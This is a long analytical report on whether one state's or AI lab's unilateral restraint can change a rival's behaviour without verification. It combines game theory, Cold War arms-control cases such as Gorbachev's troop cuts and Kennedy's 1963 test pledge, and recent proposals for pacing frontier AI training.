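# Whether unilateral restraint by one state or AI lab can change a major rival's behaviour without verification

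## What would count as restraint changing a rival's behaviour?

States and companies sometimes hold back from something they are able to do, or protest against something a rival is doing, in the hope that the rival will change its behaviour. For example, Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, delayed training its next model for at least six weeks in late 2026, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). New Zealand, which had a small navy, sent frigates to the nuclear test site at Mururoa atoll in 1973. The rival, often the stronger party, can ignore the gesture, because no treaty obliges it to respond and nobody will inspect or punish it if it carries on.

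People have long disagreed about whether unilateral restraint ever changes a rival's behaviour. NIPP's *Proceedings September 2025* (2025), from the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank, describes the belief that others will follow if the United States shows restraint as one of the enduring myths of arms control. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, wants American companies to pause AI research soon, partly to "signal seriousness to China". Much of the disagreement is about what to count, so listing examples of restraint that rivals matched or ignored would not settle it.

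### Protest, restraint and agreement

Unilateral restraint is an actor's decision to forgo something it could do, without a binding promise from anyone else to do the same. A company that lacks the chips for a training run is therefore not showing restraint when it doesn't start one.

Protest differs from restraint because the protester may have nothing to give up. A country without nuclear weapons that objects to a rival's tests has no tests of its own to suspend, so the rival can concede or continue but cannot reciprocate. Protest is still relevant here because the protester also tries to influence the rival without relying on an obligation. But a successful protest is weak evidence that rivals match restraint.

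Much restraint is not aimed at a rival. A government may scrap missiles because it cannot afford them, or a laboratory may hold back a model because the safeguards are not ready. Bunn and Holloway (1998), in *Arms Control without Treaties*, include such restraint in their account of unilateral measures. They write that a state may cut its forces simply because the cut leaves it no less secure, with no informed expectation of a particular response. They predicted that Russia would want fewer missiles than the START I treaty allowed, for budgetary and programmatic reasons, even if its parliament never approved the next treaty. If a rival does respond to such restraint, the response counts, whatever the first actor intended.

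Other restraint is meant as an invitation, in which the actor moves first and hopes for reciprocation, meaning matching restraint that a rival adopts at least partly because of the first actor's restraint. Bunn and Holloway, following earlier students of US–Soviet relations, contrast this strategy with bargaining, in which the two sides negotiate an explicit exchange and usually carry it out together. Restraint often has more than one motive. The pause that Lifland proposes would gain time whatever China did and would also send Beijing a message ahead of negotiations.

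A state that keeps a negotiated agreement is not responding to unilateral restraint, because each side has promised something to the other. Treaties are legally binding, specify who must do what, and usually provide for checks on compliance. Informal accords, such as the 1986 Stockholm Accord on military manoeuvres, are only politically binding, but they are still written bargains. A moratorium, meaning a declared and revocable halt to an activity, is unilateral if one government declares it alone but not if two agree on it.

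A single programme sometimes combines these categories. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026): Anthropic would admit outside evaluators, companies in democratic countries would coordinate on safety standards and the rate of progress, and governments would try to coordinate worldwide. He also called on governments to require other frontier companies to match the first step. If governments did so, those companies would be obeying a law, so their compliance would not show whether Anthropic's example had influenced them.

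### Verification and observability

Verification means agreed procedures by which one side checks whether another keeps a commitment. Observability is how much a rival can learn about an actor's conduct by its own means, without such procedures. Ordinary usage does not distinguish the two, and writers on arms control often use "verify" for what a spy satellite does. The difference is important here because a rival without inspection rights may still be able to learn about an actor's conduct.

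The United States and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1958 without a formal agreement or any right to inspect each other. The economist Thomas Schelling wrote about the halt while it was going on, in *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization* (Schelling 2005, first published in 1960). He conceded that nobody could be sure the halt was holding, but judged that it probably was, except possibly for the tests that were easiest to disguise. So observability comes in degrees, and it can shrink. Schelling noted that new facts or ideas found between two rounds of test-ban talks had made a ban look harder to police than it had the year before.

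A state or lab that restrains itself can choose to make its restraint easier to observe. Bunn and Holloway imagine a government that removes 50 warheads from its missiles, announces the fact and promises not to hide the work from satellites. Amodei's embedded evaluators, outside assessors with roughly an employee's access inside an AI company, are harder to classify. He calls them the key step for the "verifiability" of any commitment to slow down. But while a company invites them voluntarily, its competitors have no right to their findings and no agreed commitment to check, so the evaluators only add to what rivals can observe. They would become part of verification if companies or governments agreed on both the commitment and the access.

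A rival may also see an act of restraint but misunderstand it, for example by watching missiles leave their silos and concluding that they were obsolete. *Arms Races and Cooperation*, an article on nineteenth- and twentieth-century arms races, lists imperfect intelligence, problems of interpretation and deliberate misrepresentation among the uncertainties that complicate efforts to calm a race.

### The four tests

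Every case in the following sections, whether it concerns battleships or AI models, faces the same questions.

1. Did the rival's conduct change?
2. Do records or timing show that the restraint or protest was among the reasons?
3. Did the change last?
4. Were treaty, verification and enforcement really absent?

Behaviour here means what the rival built, tested, trained or stopped. Praise for the other side's statesmanship does not count, nor does a promise the rival has not yet acted on. The rival's actions must also be compared with a baseline, since a navy that launches four ships has shown restraint only if it would otherwise have launched more. The rival may cut one activity and shift the effort to a related one, so the comparison should cover its whole programme, not just the activity the first actor complained about.

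There is usually little evidence that one state's restraint caused a rival to change its conduct. Suppose, in an invented case, that Northland cancels two destroyers in March and invites its larger neighbour, Southland, to do likewise. In June Southland cuts its own order from eight destroyers to five, and Northland's foreign minister claims a success. A historian later finds that Southland's budget papers from the previous November already provided for only five ships, because the treasury had run out of money. Southland did change its conduct, but it would have done so without Northland's restraint.

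Suppose instead that the November budget provided for seven ships, and that the cabinet cut the number to five in June after ministers argued, according to the minutes, that Northland's cancellation had made the other two unnecessary. Money then explains the cut of one ship, and Northland's restraint helps to explain the cut of two. The case passes if the restraint made a difference to the outcome, even if it was not the only reason or the main one.

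Minutes like these are rare. Timing is the usual substitute, but it misleads when one event pushes both sides. If two rivals each slow down after a frightening accident, the order of their announcements proves little. Public statements of motive help somewhat. In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published internal measurements of the company's models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026). He wrote that he was "responding in kind" to a similar disclosure by OpenAI the month before. He was describing openness, not restraint, but few rivals state a cause so plainly. Even plain statements aren't fully reliable, since a rival can credit the other side out of courtesy or deny its influence out of pride.

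The AI industry has produced a real counterpart to the Southland budget. *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* (Understanding AI, 2024) observed that for about a year the leading laboratories had released strong small models but no dramatically better big ones. Anthropic's promised Claude 3.5 Opus had not appeared, and Google had released no new large model for more than a year. Press reports attributed this to disappointing training results. SemiAnalysis maintained that Anthropic had finished its big model and was using it to improve a smaller one, which costs less to run. Judging by release dates alone, an observer would have seen competitors slowing down together, but in neither explanation does one laboratory hold back because another did.

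No fixed number of months can establish that a rival's restraint lasted long enough to count. Battleships take years to build, and a navy that skips one year's order can make it up later. It is more useful to consider how quickly the rival could have resumed and whether it stayed restrained once doing so began to harm its interests. A halt that ends when the rival's next weapon is ready for testing may have been little more than a gap in the schedule.

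The last test is the hardest to pass cleanly. Scholars use *tacit bargaining* to mean trying to influence a rival's policy through actions instead of diplomatic exchanges. *Tacit Bargaining and Arms Control* (2011) distinguishes it from coercion because the outcome depends on joint, voluntary behaviour. By that standard, a government that gives way to a trade boycott or a court order is not following a rival's example. But states rarely rely on purely tacit or purely formal means, according to the same article. Bunn and Holloway write that in most of the cases where cooperation resulted, the two sides had talked before either of them acted. Prior conversation therefore does not disqualify a case in this report, although an exchange of promises does.

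If two states hold back informally for several years and then sign a treaty with inspections, only the informal period is evidence about unverified restraint, while the decades after signing are evidence about treaties. The early restraint may deserve credit for making the treaty possible, but not for how long the treaty lasts.

### What a company delays when it delays a training run

Applying these tests to AI requires some idea of what a company stops when it says it is holding back. A frontier training run is the computation that produces a model at least as capable as any existing one. It has stages, and a company can postpone one while continuing the others.

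Pretraining is the first stage and usually the largest. The model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in an enormous body of text and other data. After each batch of predictions, the training program adjusts the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its output, to make the right token more probable next time. In 2024, Amodei said this stage could last months and use tens of thousands of specialised chips, The Decoder reported in *Anthropic delays next-gen AI model Opus 3.5 with no new timeline*.

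Engineers track progress by a model's *loss*, or log-perplexity, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct next token, averaged over all the tokens in a test set. A lower loss is better. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives figures of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for the latest model, all measured on OpenAI's own code.

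Reinforcement learning comes afterwards. The model attempts tasks, a person or a program scores the attempts, and training makes the behaviour that scored well more likely. According to Kaplan, this stage teaches a model to solve science problems, write code and behave as a helpful and honest assistant, and pretraining loss does not reflect it at all. A third activity, called inference, is running the finished model for customers, which uses many chips but does not change the weights.

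A leading company can postpone pretraining and continue the later stages, because those need only a pretrained model and it already has one. It can keep training that model with reinforcement learning and selling access to it, and it can use the chips reserved for the postponed run for either purpose. Researchers can also keep testing ideas for the next pretraining run at small scale. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that smaller internal research and development continued during Anthropic's delay. Pachocki remarks that advances in algorithms can blur the boundaries between the stages.

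A company that postpones only pretraining gives up more at some times than at others. TheZvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), points out that OpenAI's loss barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and infers that nearly all of its progress in that period came from later training and the shift to models that reason at length. Pausing pretraining during those years might have set OpenAI back only a little, but it would probably set the company back more now. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the same loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. These figures describe one company and one test set, and TheZvi reports a suspicion that the acceleration is partly an artefact of measurement.

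Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, doubt that limits on pretraining would hold progress back for long. They find it plausible that existing pretrained models are already good enough for further reinforcement learning to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build smarter systems. They also describe an *overhang*, in which a company's researchers keep discovering better algorithms during the delay and the company saves them for when it resumes. It then progresses very quickly, perhaps nearly back to the original trend. Starting a training run six months late might therefore leave a much smaller gap in capability a year later. In AI, a test of whether a change in a rival's behaviour lasted has to cover what its models can do as well as when it trained them.

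Most current proposals aim at less than a halt. One is pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. Amodei uses the word in this sense, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) he repeated that he considers stopping or pausing AI development both infeasible and undesirable. Pacing makes a rival's response harder to establish than it was for nuclear tests, where a state either exploded something or did not. A company that paces itself goes on training and releasing models, so to show that it slowed down, an outsider must first estimate how fast it would otherwise have gone.

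## Why would a rival respond to restraint it cannot check?

A rival that cannot check whether a competitor has held back has to guess. It will need more or less confidence before holding back too, depending on what it would gain by racing alone and what it would lose by being the only one to stop. Game theorists usually describe these stakes with one of two games.

### The stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma

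In Rousseau's stag hunt, several hunters can trap a stag if they all stay at their posts, but if one leaves to chase a rabbit, the others get nothing. Each hunter prefers a share of the stag but will stay only if he expects the others to stay. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, compared trapping the stag to disarming together, and chasing the rabbit to keeping a large arsenal while others disarm. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side most prefers to race alone, so in a single round it will race whatever the other does.

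The two games can differ by a single number. The payoffs below are illustrative, and higher is better.

| Outcome for one side | Stag hunt | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 4 | 4 |
| It races alone | 3 | 5 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 |
| It holds back alone | 0 | 0 |

Suppose a state in the stag hunt thinks its rival will hold back with probability p. If the state holds back, it gets 4 with probability p and nothing otherwise, so its expected payoff is 4p. If it races, its expected payoff is 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Holding back is at least as good when 4p ≥ 2 + p, so p must be at least 2/3. If the state thinks the probability is 60 per cent, its expected payoff is 2.6 from racing and 2.4 from holding back, so it races even if it sincerely wants mutual restraint.

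In the prisoner's dilemma, if p is the probability that the rival shows restraint, the expected payoff from racing is 5p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 3p. This exceeds the expected payoff from restraint, 4p, for every possible p. Even a state that was certain of its rival's restraint would race, because it would get 5 instead of 4, so perfect inspection would not help in a single round of this game.

Outsiders cannot easily tell which game two rivals are playing, since both games can end in an arms race. According to *Tacit Bargaining and Arms Control*, a race requires only that each side prefer mutual escalation to reducing its own arms alone, and the two sides may have different preferences. Scholars have often assumed the bleaker game, the prisoner's dilemma. The 1998 article *Bargaining Enforcement and International Cooperation* lists arms levels among the subjects they have treated this way.

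Governments may also fail to consider mutual restraint. Jervis cites a British army memorandum of 1903 about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Its author compared what would happen if Britain built a line alone, if Russia built one alone and if both did, but never mentioned the possibility that neither would. He concluded that Britain should build.

### What repetition changes

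States and companies usually face each other more than once. In *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), the political scientist Robert Axelrod recommended a strategy called tit-for-tat: cooperate in the first round, then copy the other side's previous move. *Tit-for-tat and the Negotiation of Nuclear Arms Control* notes that the book won wide acclaim because it promised a way to cooperate in prisoner's dilemmas.

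The payoffs in the right-hand column show why restraint can work. Let w be the chance that each round is followed by another. Against a rival that plays tit-for-tat, a state that always holds back has an expected total of 4/(1 − w). A state that always races gets 5 in the first round and 2 in every later round, for an expected total of 5 + 2w/(1 − w). Always racing gives the higher total only when w is below 1/3. Each side holds back to avoid a worse future, so neither needs to think well of the other.

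However, a rival can retaliate only against what it notices. If it takes two rounds to notice that the other side has resumed racing, w must be at least 0.58, and if it takes four, at least 0.76. Repetition can therefore replace inspection only where each side can learn enough about the other by its own means, so it matters how much of AI training outsiders can see. Each side must also care about later rounds, and a government or company that expects the next weapon or model to settle the contest for good has little reason to.

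Jervis recommends breaking a large exchange into many small ones. Each side can then see whether the other has cooperated before it risks any more, and a single betrayal does little damage. Charles Osgood's method of small, announced concessions follows similar reasoning.

### What makes restraint less dangerous

Many steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. Jervis calls this the security dilemma, and much of his article is about what makes it milder. In the stag hunt above, raising the payoff for holding back alone from 0 to 1 lowers the required confidence from 2/3 to 1/2. Adding a point to the payoff for mutual restraint has the same effect, as does subtracting a point from the payoff for either racing alone or mutual racing.

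Of these four payoffs, Jervis gives most weight to the cost of being exploited. A state that can survive being cheated does not have to race out of fear and can wait to see what its rival does. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain, an island with stable politics, could let minor wars on the Continent run their course and confront an aggressor once its aims were clear. Austria had strong powers on every side and could not wait, so its chancellor, Metternich, claimed a right to supervise the internal affairs of weaker neighbours.

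Americans disagreed on the same point in the debate over the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme thought the United States was far enough ahead to be safe even if the Soviet Union took the lead in that one weapon. Supporters thought catastrophe was almost certain if the Soviets got it first. The two camps could have agreed about Soviet intentions and still disagreed about whether restraint was safe.

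Strength can also make a rival harder to influence because, as Jervis points out, others have little leverage over a state that would barely be hurt by a breakdown of cooperation. Restraint is most likely to succeed when neither side would suffer greatly from being cheated but a long race would badly hurt both.

Military technology affects the risks of restraint in two ways. Where defence is easier than attack, a state can answer a rival's build-up with a smaller one and can safely react more slowly. Where others can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones, a state can protect itself without looking like an aggressor. It can give up only its offensive weapons, which makes restraint less dangerous and lets its rival learn more from it. A fort is fairly easy to classify, because it cannot advance into enemy territory. Anti-aircraft missiles seem defensive too, but Egypt used them to cover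 its attack on Israel in 1973. An AI model that finds flaws in software would be at least as hard to classify, because finding flaws helps both those who repair them and those who exploit them.

Leaders' beliefs about technology matter as much as the technology itself. Before 1914, European governments thought attack had a large advantage, so waiting looked reckless. In the war that followed, trenches and machine guns gave the defence an overwhelming advantage. Jervis argues that if the governments had known this beforehand, they would have rushed to their own trenches instead of into enemy territory.

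### Trust and costly signals

Lower stakes reduce the confidence that a rival needs. An actor can also try to raise its rival's confidence by showing what kind of actor it is. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, modelled how this might work when neither side can see the other's intentions. In his model, a trustworthy actor would return cooperation, as in the stag hunt, and an untrustworthy one would exploit it, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Kydd defines trust as the belief that the other side is "willing to reciprocate cooperation" (quoted in E-International Relations' *Does Cooperation at the International Level Require Trust?*), so it can be written as a probability. If trustworthy rivals hold back and untrustworthy ones race, the 2/3 calculated above is the minimum trust that a rival needs.

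A costly signal is an act that an actor with hostile intentions would lose too much by imitating. Suppose a government thinks there is a 0.5 chance that a rival company is trustworthy, and the company then pauses a programme. The government believes that 90 per cent of trustworthy companies would pause, and 30 per cent of untrustworthy ones. Among 100 such companies, 45 would be trustworthy and pause, and 15 would be untrustworthy and pause. The government's estimate of the chance that the company is trustworthy therefore rises to 45/60, or 0.75. This is above the government's threshold for holding back, so it holds back too.

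Now suppose that 80 per cent of untrustworthy companies could afford to fake the pause. All 40 would do so, and the government's trust would reach only 45/85, or about 0.53. It would keep racing despite seeing the same pause. In this example, the pause changes the government's behaviour only if no more than 45 per cent of untrustworthy companies would make it.

If the government starts out deeply suspicious, one signal may not be enough. If its trust begins at 0.2, the harder-to-fake pause raises it to about 0.43, and a second, equally informative signal raises it to about 0.69. The second signal has to involve a new risk, because the government would learn very little from an extension of the first pause that added no risk.

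Sacrifice alone doesn't make a signal convincing. Suppose both sides are racing and each gets 2. If a signal persuades the rival to stop, an honest sender will stop too and get 4, a gain of 2, while a dishonest sender will keep racing and get 5, a gain of 3. A signal that requires the same sacrifice from both is therefore more worthwhile for the dishonest sender. Kydd's central result is that reassurance is possible when trustworthy actors are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. The sender therefore has to give up something that an exploiter particularly wants, such as tanks for an invasion or time to pull ahead.

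The safest forms of restraint are often the least convincing because they are easy to reverse. According to *Tacit Bargaining and Arms Control*, Richard Garwin proposed in 1985 that the United States temporarily halve its nuclear forces and invite the Soviet Union to follow within six weeks. Half the submarines would sail to the Antarctic, half the bombers would go into storage, and crews would pile 20 metres of earth on half the silos of one type of missile. Soviet observers could probably have seen much of this. But a hostile government could have done the same and reversed it later, so the step would have shown less about American intentions than scrapping the weapons. A short delay in AI training has the same drawback because the state or lab can resume training later.

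Scholars disagree about how often a workable signal exists, according to Yoder and Haynes (2020), who tested Kydd's model in laboratory experiments. Offensive realists hold that states must assume the worst about one another, so even two peaceful states will compete. Their opponents reply that such states should always be able to find a signal that requires enough sacrifice to be believed without being too risky to send. Yoder and Haynes also note that there is little empirical work on reassurance between states.

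### Gorbachev's troop cuts

The best-known historical example is Mikhail Gorbachev's speech to the United Nations in December 1988. He announced that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by 500,000 troops and withdraw many soldiers and weapons from eastern Europe, without asking for anything in exchange. *The Gorbachev Cuts*, an article published in a socialist magazine in March 1989, listed 10,000 tanks, 8,500 artillery pieces and 800 combat aircraft among the reductions, which were to take two years. It described the scrapping of six of the fifteen tank divisions stationed furthest forward as particularly significant.

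Kydd reads this period as a case of costly signalling, in which Gorbachev won American trust by doing things an expansionist leader would not have done, such as withdrawing from Afghanistan and eastern Europe. The withdrawal of tank divisions fits this model better than the cut of half a million troops, because an army that meant to invade western Europe would need forward-based tanks far more than conscripts spread across the Soviet Union.

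Not all American officials took it that way. The introduction to the National Intelligence Council's *Status of Soviet Unilateral Withdrawals* notes that Soviet conventional forces in Europe would still have exceeded NATO's after the cuts. Some members of the new Bush administration suspected a scheme to divide the United States from allies such as West Germany. In the model's terms, they thought an untrustworthy Soviet Union might well have made the same gesture.

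The Soviet Union also had domestic reasons for the cuts. *The Gorbachev Cuts* points to a falling number of eighteen-year-olds, opposition to conscription in the Baltic republics and among students, and a defence minister who wanted a smaller, more professional army. A hostile government with the same problems might also have sent conscripts home. The more an observer attributes the cuts to these problems, the less the cuts should raise trust.

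Bowen (2021), in *Getting Your Message Across*, explains the change in American opinion differently, emphasising that American policymakers believed the Soviet signals that put Soviet leaders at political risk at home. On that view, Washington might have learned more from the reaction of Soviet generals than from the number of tanks. Forsberg (1999), in *Power, interests and trust*, is closer to Kydd, arguing that the end of the Cold War can be told as a story of developing trust.

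Gorbachev's cuts do poorly on the report's four tests. They probably helped to change what American leaders believed, but that is different from changing what they did. The large Western reductions in Europe came with a treaty on conventional forces, signed in November 1990, that included agreed limits and inspections. The speech may have made that treaty easier to reach, but it is much weaker evidence that the United States would have matched the cuts without one. The history is also not a very severe test of the model, because models of this kind can accommodate almost any behaviour with suitable assumptions about beliefs and payoffs.

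### How misreading spoils reciprocity

So far we have assumed that the rival sees the restraint correctly and doubts only the motive. If it also misreads what the other state did, tit-for-tat can leave both worse off. Suppose two states are holding back in the repeated prisoner's dilemma and each is getting 4 a round. In one round, the first state mistakenly concludes that the second has raced. It races in the next round, the second state copies it in the round after, and they keep taking turns. Each now averages 2.5 a round. One more mistake can leave them both racing and getting 2 a round, though neither intended to cheat.

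A consistent bias undermines reciprocal restraint more slowly. If each side perceives the other's cuts as a fifth smaller than they are and matches what it perceives, a cut of 100 missiles leads to a reply of 80, then 64, then about 51, and so on until the cuts stop.

*Tacit Bargaining and Arms Control* examined such problems by simulation. One state tried various strategies on a rival that might reciprocate, might continue its build-up whatever happened, or might answer each cooperative gesture with a smaller one. The simulation included a perceptual bias. According to the article, a larger bias would have made tacit bargaining almost impossible, and a smaller one would have been "historically naive". *Arms Races and Cooperation* adds problems of control. A local commander may act more aggressively than his government wanted, and the rival will see only the act.

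Leaders are especially prone to assume that their good intentions are obvious. Jervis quotes a 1949 US Senate exchange in which Secretary of State Dean Acheson agreed that only a nation planning aggression had cause to fear the NATO treaty. By that reasoning, a Soviet objection to the treaty was evidence that the Soviets were planning aggression. *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (2025) recounts that before 1914, according to Edward Grey, then Britain's foreign secretary, both sides had read each other's arms purchases as hostile. A state that thinks its restraint is plainly generous can similarly mistake a rival's cautious half-measure for an insult.

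### When restraint encourages the rival

Even a rival that sees the restraint and believes in it may respond by doing more of what the first actor gave up. The economist Michael Hoel analysed this possibility for pollution in *Global environmental problems* (1991). He found that when one country cuts emissions first to set an example, as environmental groups often urge, total emissions will at best fall by less than the cut itself, and at worst may rise.

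In a simple version, two similar countries each emit 6 units. A country's gain from emitting one more unit is 12 minus its own emissions, and the harm it suffers from that unit is half the two countries' total emissions. At 6 units each, the gain and the harm are both 6, so neither country wants to change. If one country then cuts its emissions to 3, an extra unit does less harm, and the other country raises its emissions to 7, where the gain and the harm are both 5. Total emissions fall from 12 to 10 rather than to 9, because the other country's increase cancels a third of the cut.

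The second country in this example emits more because the first has made it safer to do so, even though neither is hostile or deceived. An AI company could similarly speed up because a competitor's delay has made the race look less dangerous. Zagonari (1998) points out in *International Pollution Problems* that Hoel's framework is static. The framework therefore leaves out reputation and retaliation, which would matter if the interaction were repeated. It also doesn't allow for the possibility that one country's restraint changes what the other wants.

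Jervis describes a similar problem in military affairs. If mutual racing becomes the worst outcome for both sides, the game turns into Chicken, in which each side wants to press on while the other gives way. A state that visibly stops then shows its rival that racing is safe. Restraint may calm a rival that is racing out of fear, but it gives a rival that wants to win a chance to get ahead. British leaders misjudged Germany's motives in the 1930s. They believed that Hitler had limited and legitimate grievances, and they followed a policy that would have suited an insecure Germany.

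### Reasons to respond that need no trust

A rival may also change its behaviour without judging the first actor's motives, most simply by imitation. A company may copy a competitor's practice because it assumes the competitor had good reasons, or because customers and employees have come to expect it. The original restraint need not be real, since a rival can copy a practice that the first actor only claimed to follow.

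Shame works through third parties. Jervis notes that other states have sometimes frowned on exploitation, costing the exploiter prestige, and that they may later arm against the exploiter or oppose it. After 1871, Bismarck wanted the other powers to help him preserve the existing order, but his earlier wars had made them distrust him. One actor's restraint can make a rival's continued racing look worse, but this can only influence the rival if onlookers can see what it is doing and it cares what they think.

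Restraint can also change politics inside the rival's country or alliance. Officials there who want to spend money on something else can argue that the threat has shrunk, and supporters of the arms programme lose one of their best arguments. Members of the Bush administration who distrusted Gorbachev feared that his cuts would encourage the public in allied countries to support reductions. The cuts could have that effect without convincing the officials themselves.

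Finally, restraint can influence a rival by revealing new information about the danger. If an actor gives up something valuable because it has discovered a hazard, its rival may conclude that the activity is dangerous for anyone who tries it. Suppose the rival was playing the prisoner's dilemma above, and the discovery lowers its payoff for racing alone from 5 to 3. It is now in a stag hunt and may respond to reassurance. If the discovery also lowers the payoff for mutual racing from 2 to −1, the rival does better to hold back whether the first actor has really stopped (4 instead of 3) or was lying (0 instead of −1), so it has no need to check.

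The rival still has to believe the hazard is real, and the warning comes from a competitor that would benefit if the rival slowed down. A delay that sets the competitor back is more persuasive than a warning alone, because the competitor loses something if the hazard is imaginary. But a delay is also ambiguous, since a company may announce one because a training run failed for ordinary technical reasons.

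## Do small, announced concessions draw concessions in return?

A rival that notices a competitor's delay may attribute it to technical trouble. Charles Osgood, a psychologist at the University of Illinois, thought a state could avoid much of this confusion by announcing its concessions in advance, and limit the danger by starting with small ones. He called this method GRIT (graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction) and described it in a 1960 report, *Graduated reciprocation in tension-reduction*, and a 1962 book, *An Alternative to War or Surrender*.

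Osgood observed that arms races already work by reciprocation. When one state adds missiles, its rival often does too, though no treaty obliges it to. He told Tocsin, a student disarmament group at Harvard, that this pattern offered some hope of halting the race, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'* (1961). In his book he called GRIT "an arms race in reverse".

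### Osgood's rules

The state announces each concession before making it, says that it belongs to a deliberate policy of reducing tension, and invites the rival to respond in some form. An article in the Clinton St. Quarterly (1987), an American magazine, quotes this rule and five others from the book. By announcing the concession, the state tells the rival that it is not a budget cut or an accident. The rival also learns what to look for, which helps if there are no inspectors. The state does not demand a response, because leaders who might have matched a concession can find it humiliating to obey an ultimatum.

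The state then carries out the step on schedule, whether or not the rival has replied. Osgood wanted initiatives to continue "over a considerable time period" even if nothing came back at first, or if trouble broke out elsewhere. One gesture may not be enough, as the payoffs in the previous section show. Suppose two states are stuck in mutual racing, each copying the other's last move and getting 2 a round. The first holds back once and gets 0. The second holds back in the next round, but if the first has gone back to copying, the first races in that round, and the two take turns holding back from then on. If the first instead holds back for a second round, both are holding back and each gets 4. The first state has then recovered its loss, and it is ahead from the third round. If the rival responded only after five rounds, the first state would need five rounds of mutual restraint to recover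 its loss.

Osgood limited this loss by making the early steps small and enlarging them only as the rival reciprocated. He also wanted the state to keep its ability to retaliate, including its nuclear deterrent, so that a rival could not win a war by exploiting a concession. By 1980 he had expanded his rules to ten criteria, which put much more emphasis on protecting the state if its rival defected, as Bidgood notes in *Just GRIT and Bear It* (2021).

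Under GRIT, a state should also spread its concessions across science, trade, culture and law as well as weapons, so that it doesn't repeatedly weaken itself in one area. The rival should not be able to predict each concession before it is announced, which leaves it less time to prepare to take advantage. The rival can respond in whatever area it finds easiest. This flexibility makes GRIT more practical but harder to test, because almost any friendly act in the following months can be counted as a response.

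Enlarging the steps also increases the temptation to cheat. Bidgood cites Nicholas Wheeler, who studies trust between states, as objecting that nothing in GRIT ensures that an actor which behaved well when little was at stake will do so when the temptation is greater. Suppose one state scraps 10 missiles, then 20, then 40. A rival that intends to cheat can match the first two cuts without falling behind, because both sides have lost 30. If it then keeps its missiles while the first state scraps 40, it leads by 40. A rival planning to cheat could easily have made the earlier cuts, so they should not have raised trust by much.

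### Kennedy's speech and the Soviet replies

The best-known use of such a strategy began on 10 June 1963, when President John F. Kennedy spoke at American University in Washington. The United States and the Soviet Union had tested more than 200 nuclear weapons in 1961 and 1962, after an earlier informal halt collapsed (Burr and Montford, 2003, *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*). Kennedy asked Americans to re-examine their attitude to the Soviet Union and announced that talks on a comprehensive test ban would soon begin in Moscow. He then said that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other states did not, adding, "We will not be the first to resume" (Office of the Historian, *328. Editorial Note*).

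Kennedy's pledge followed several of Osgood's rules. He made it publicly, presented it as evidence of good faith and invited others to match it. It was also easy to reverse. On 18 June, American officials discussed preparations for further tests and made decisions on atmospheric tests overseas and improvements at a Pacific test site, according to the list of documents in the Office of the Historian's *June 1963*. The United States gave up little in the short run, because its last series of atmospheric tests had ended the previous November.

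The Soviet government reacted quickly. Murrow (1963) told Kennedy that week, in *129. Memorandum From the Director of the United States Information Agency (Murrow)*, that *Izvestia*, one of the main Soviet newspapers, had printed the speech in full. According to the Clinton St. Quarterly, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev ordered a halt to the production of strategic bombers five days after the speech, and within ten days negotiators had agreed on a hotline between the two capitals. The Soviet Union also refrained from atmospheric tests while the talks went on.

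The US government was not sure the Soviet Union would refrain from testing. Four days after the speech, it told its ambassador in Paris to mention "disturbing indications" that a new series of Soviet tests was about to begin, according to the Office of the Historian's *295. Editorial Note*. A week later Kennedy wrote to the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, about a second suspicious event near Semipalatinsk, where the Soviet Union had a test site.

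The negotiators met Khrushchev in Moscow on 15 July. He withdrew an earlier offer of two or three inspections a year, and the American and British envoys said they would accept a ban without inspection on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The three governments initialled a treaty on 25 July and signed it on 5 August, and it took effect on 10 October, according to the Office of the Historian's *338. Editorial Note*. Only Kennedy's pledge and Soviet goodwill therefore restrained the two sides for the eight weeks before the signing, or for four months if one counts until the treaty took effect.

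"The Kennedy Experiment" (1967), an article by the sociologist Amitai Etzioni, treats these months as a test of the psychological theory. Etzioni argued that the gestures had reduced tension and drawn Soviet gestures in reply, although few had much military importance. He also tried to explain why they stopped in the autumn. In passages quoted in the Clinton St. Quarterly, he writes that public hopes were rising too fast for the administration, that West Germany and other allies objected more and more bitterly, and that an election was approaching. The Soviet Union had also begun to offer its own initiatives. If Washington didn't match them, it would spoil the new mood, but if it did, it risked losing control of the process.

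If Etzioni is right, success can lead a state to abandon GRIT, because its voters and allies may dislike the results. Osgood's rules protect the state that moves first from a rival that cheats, but they do little to help its government withstand this opposition.

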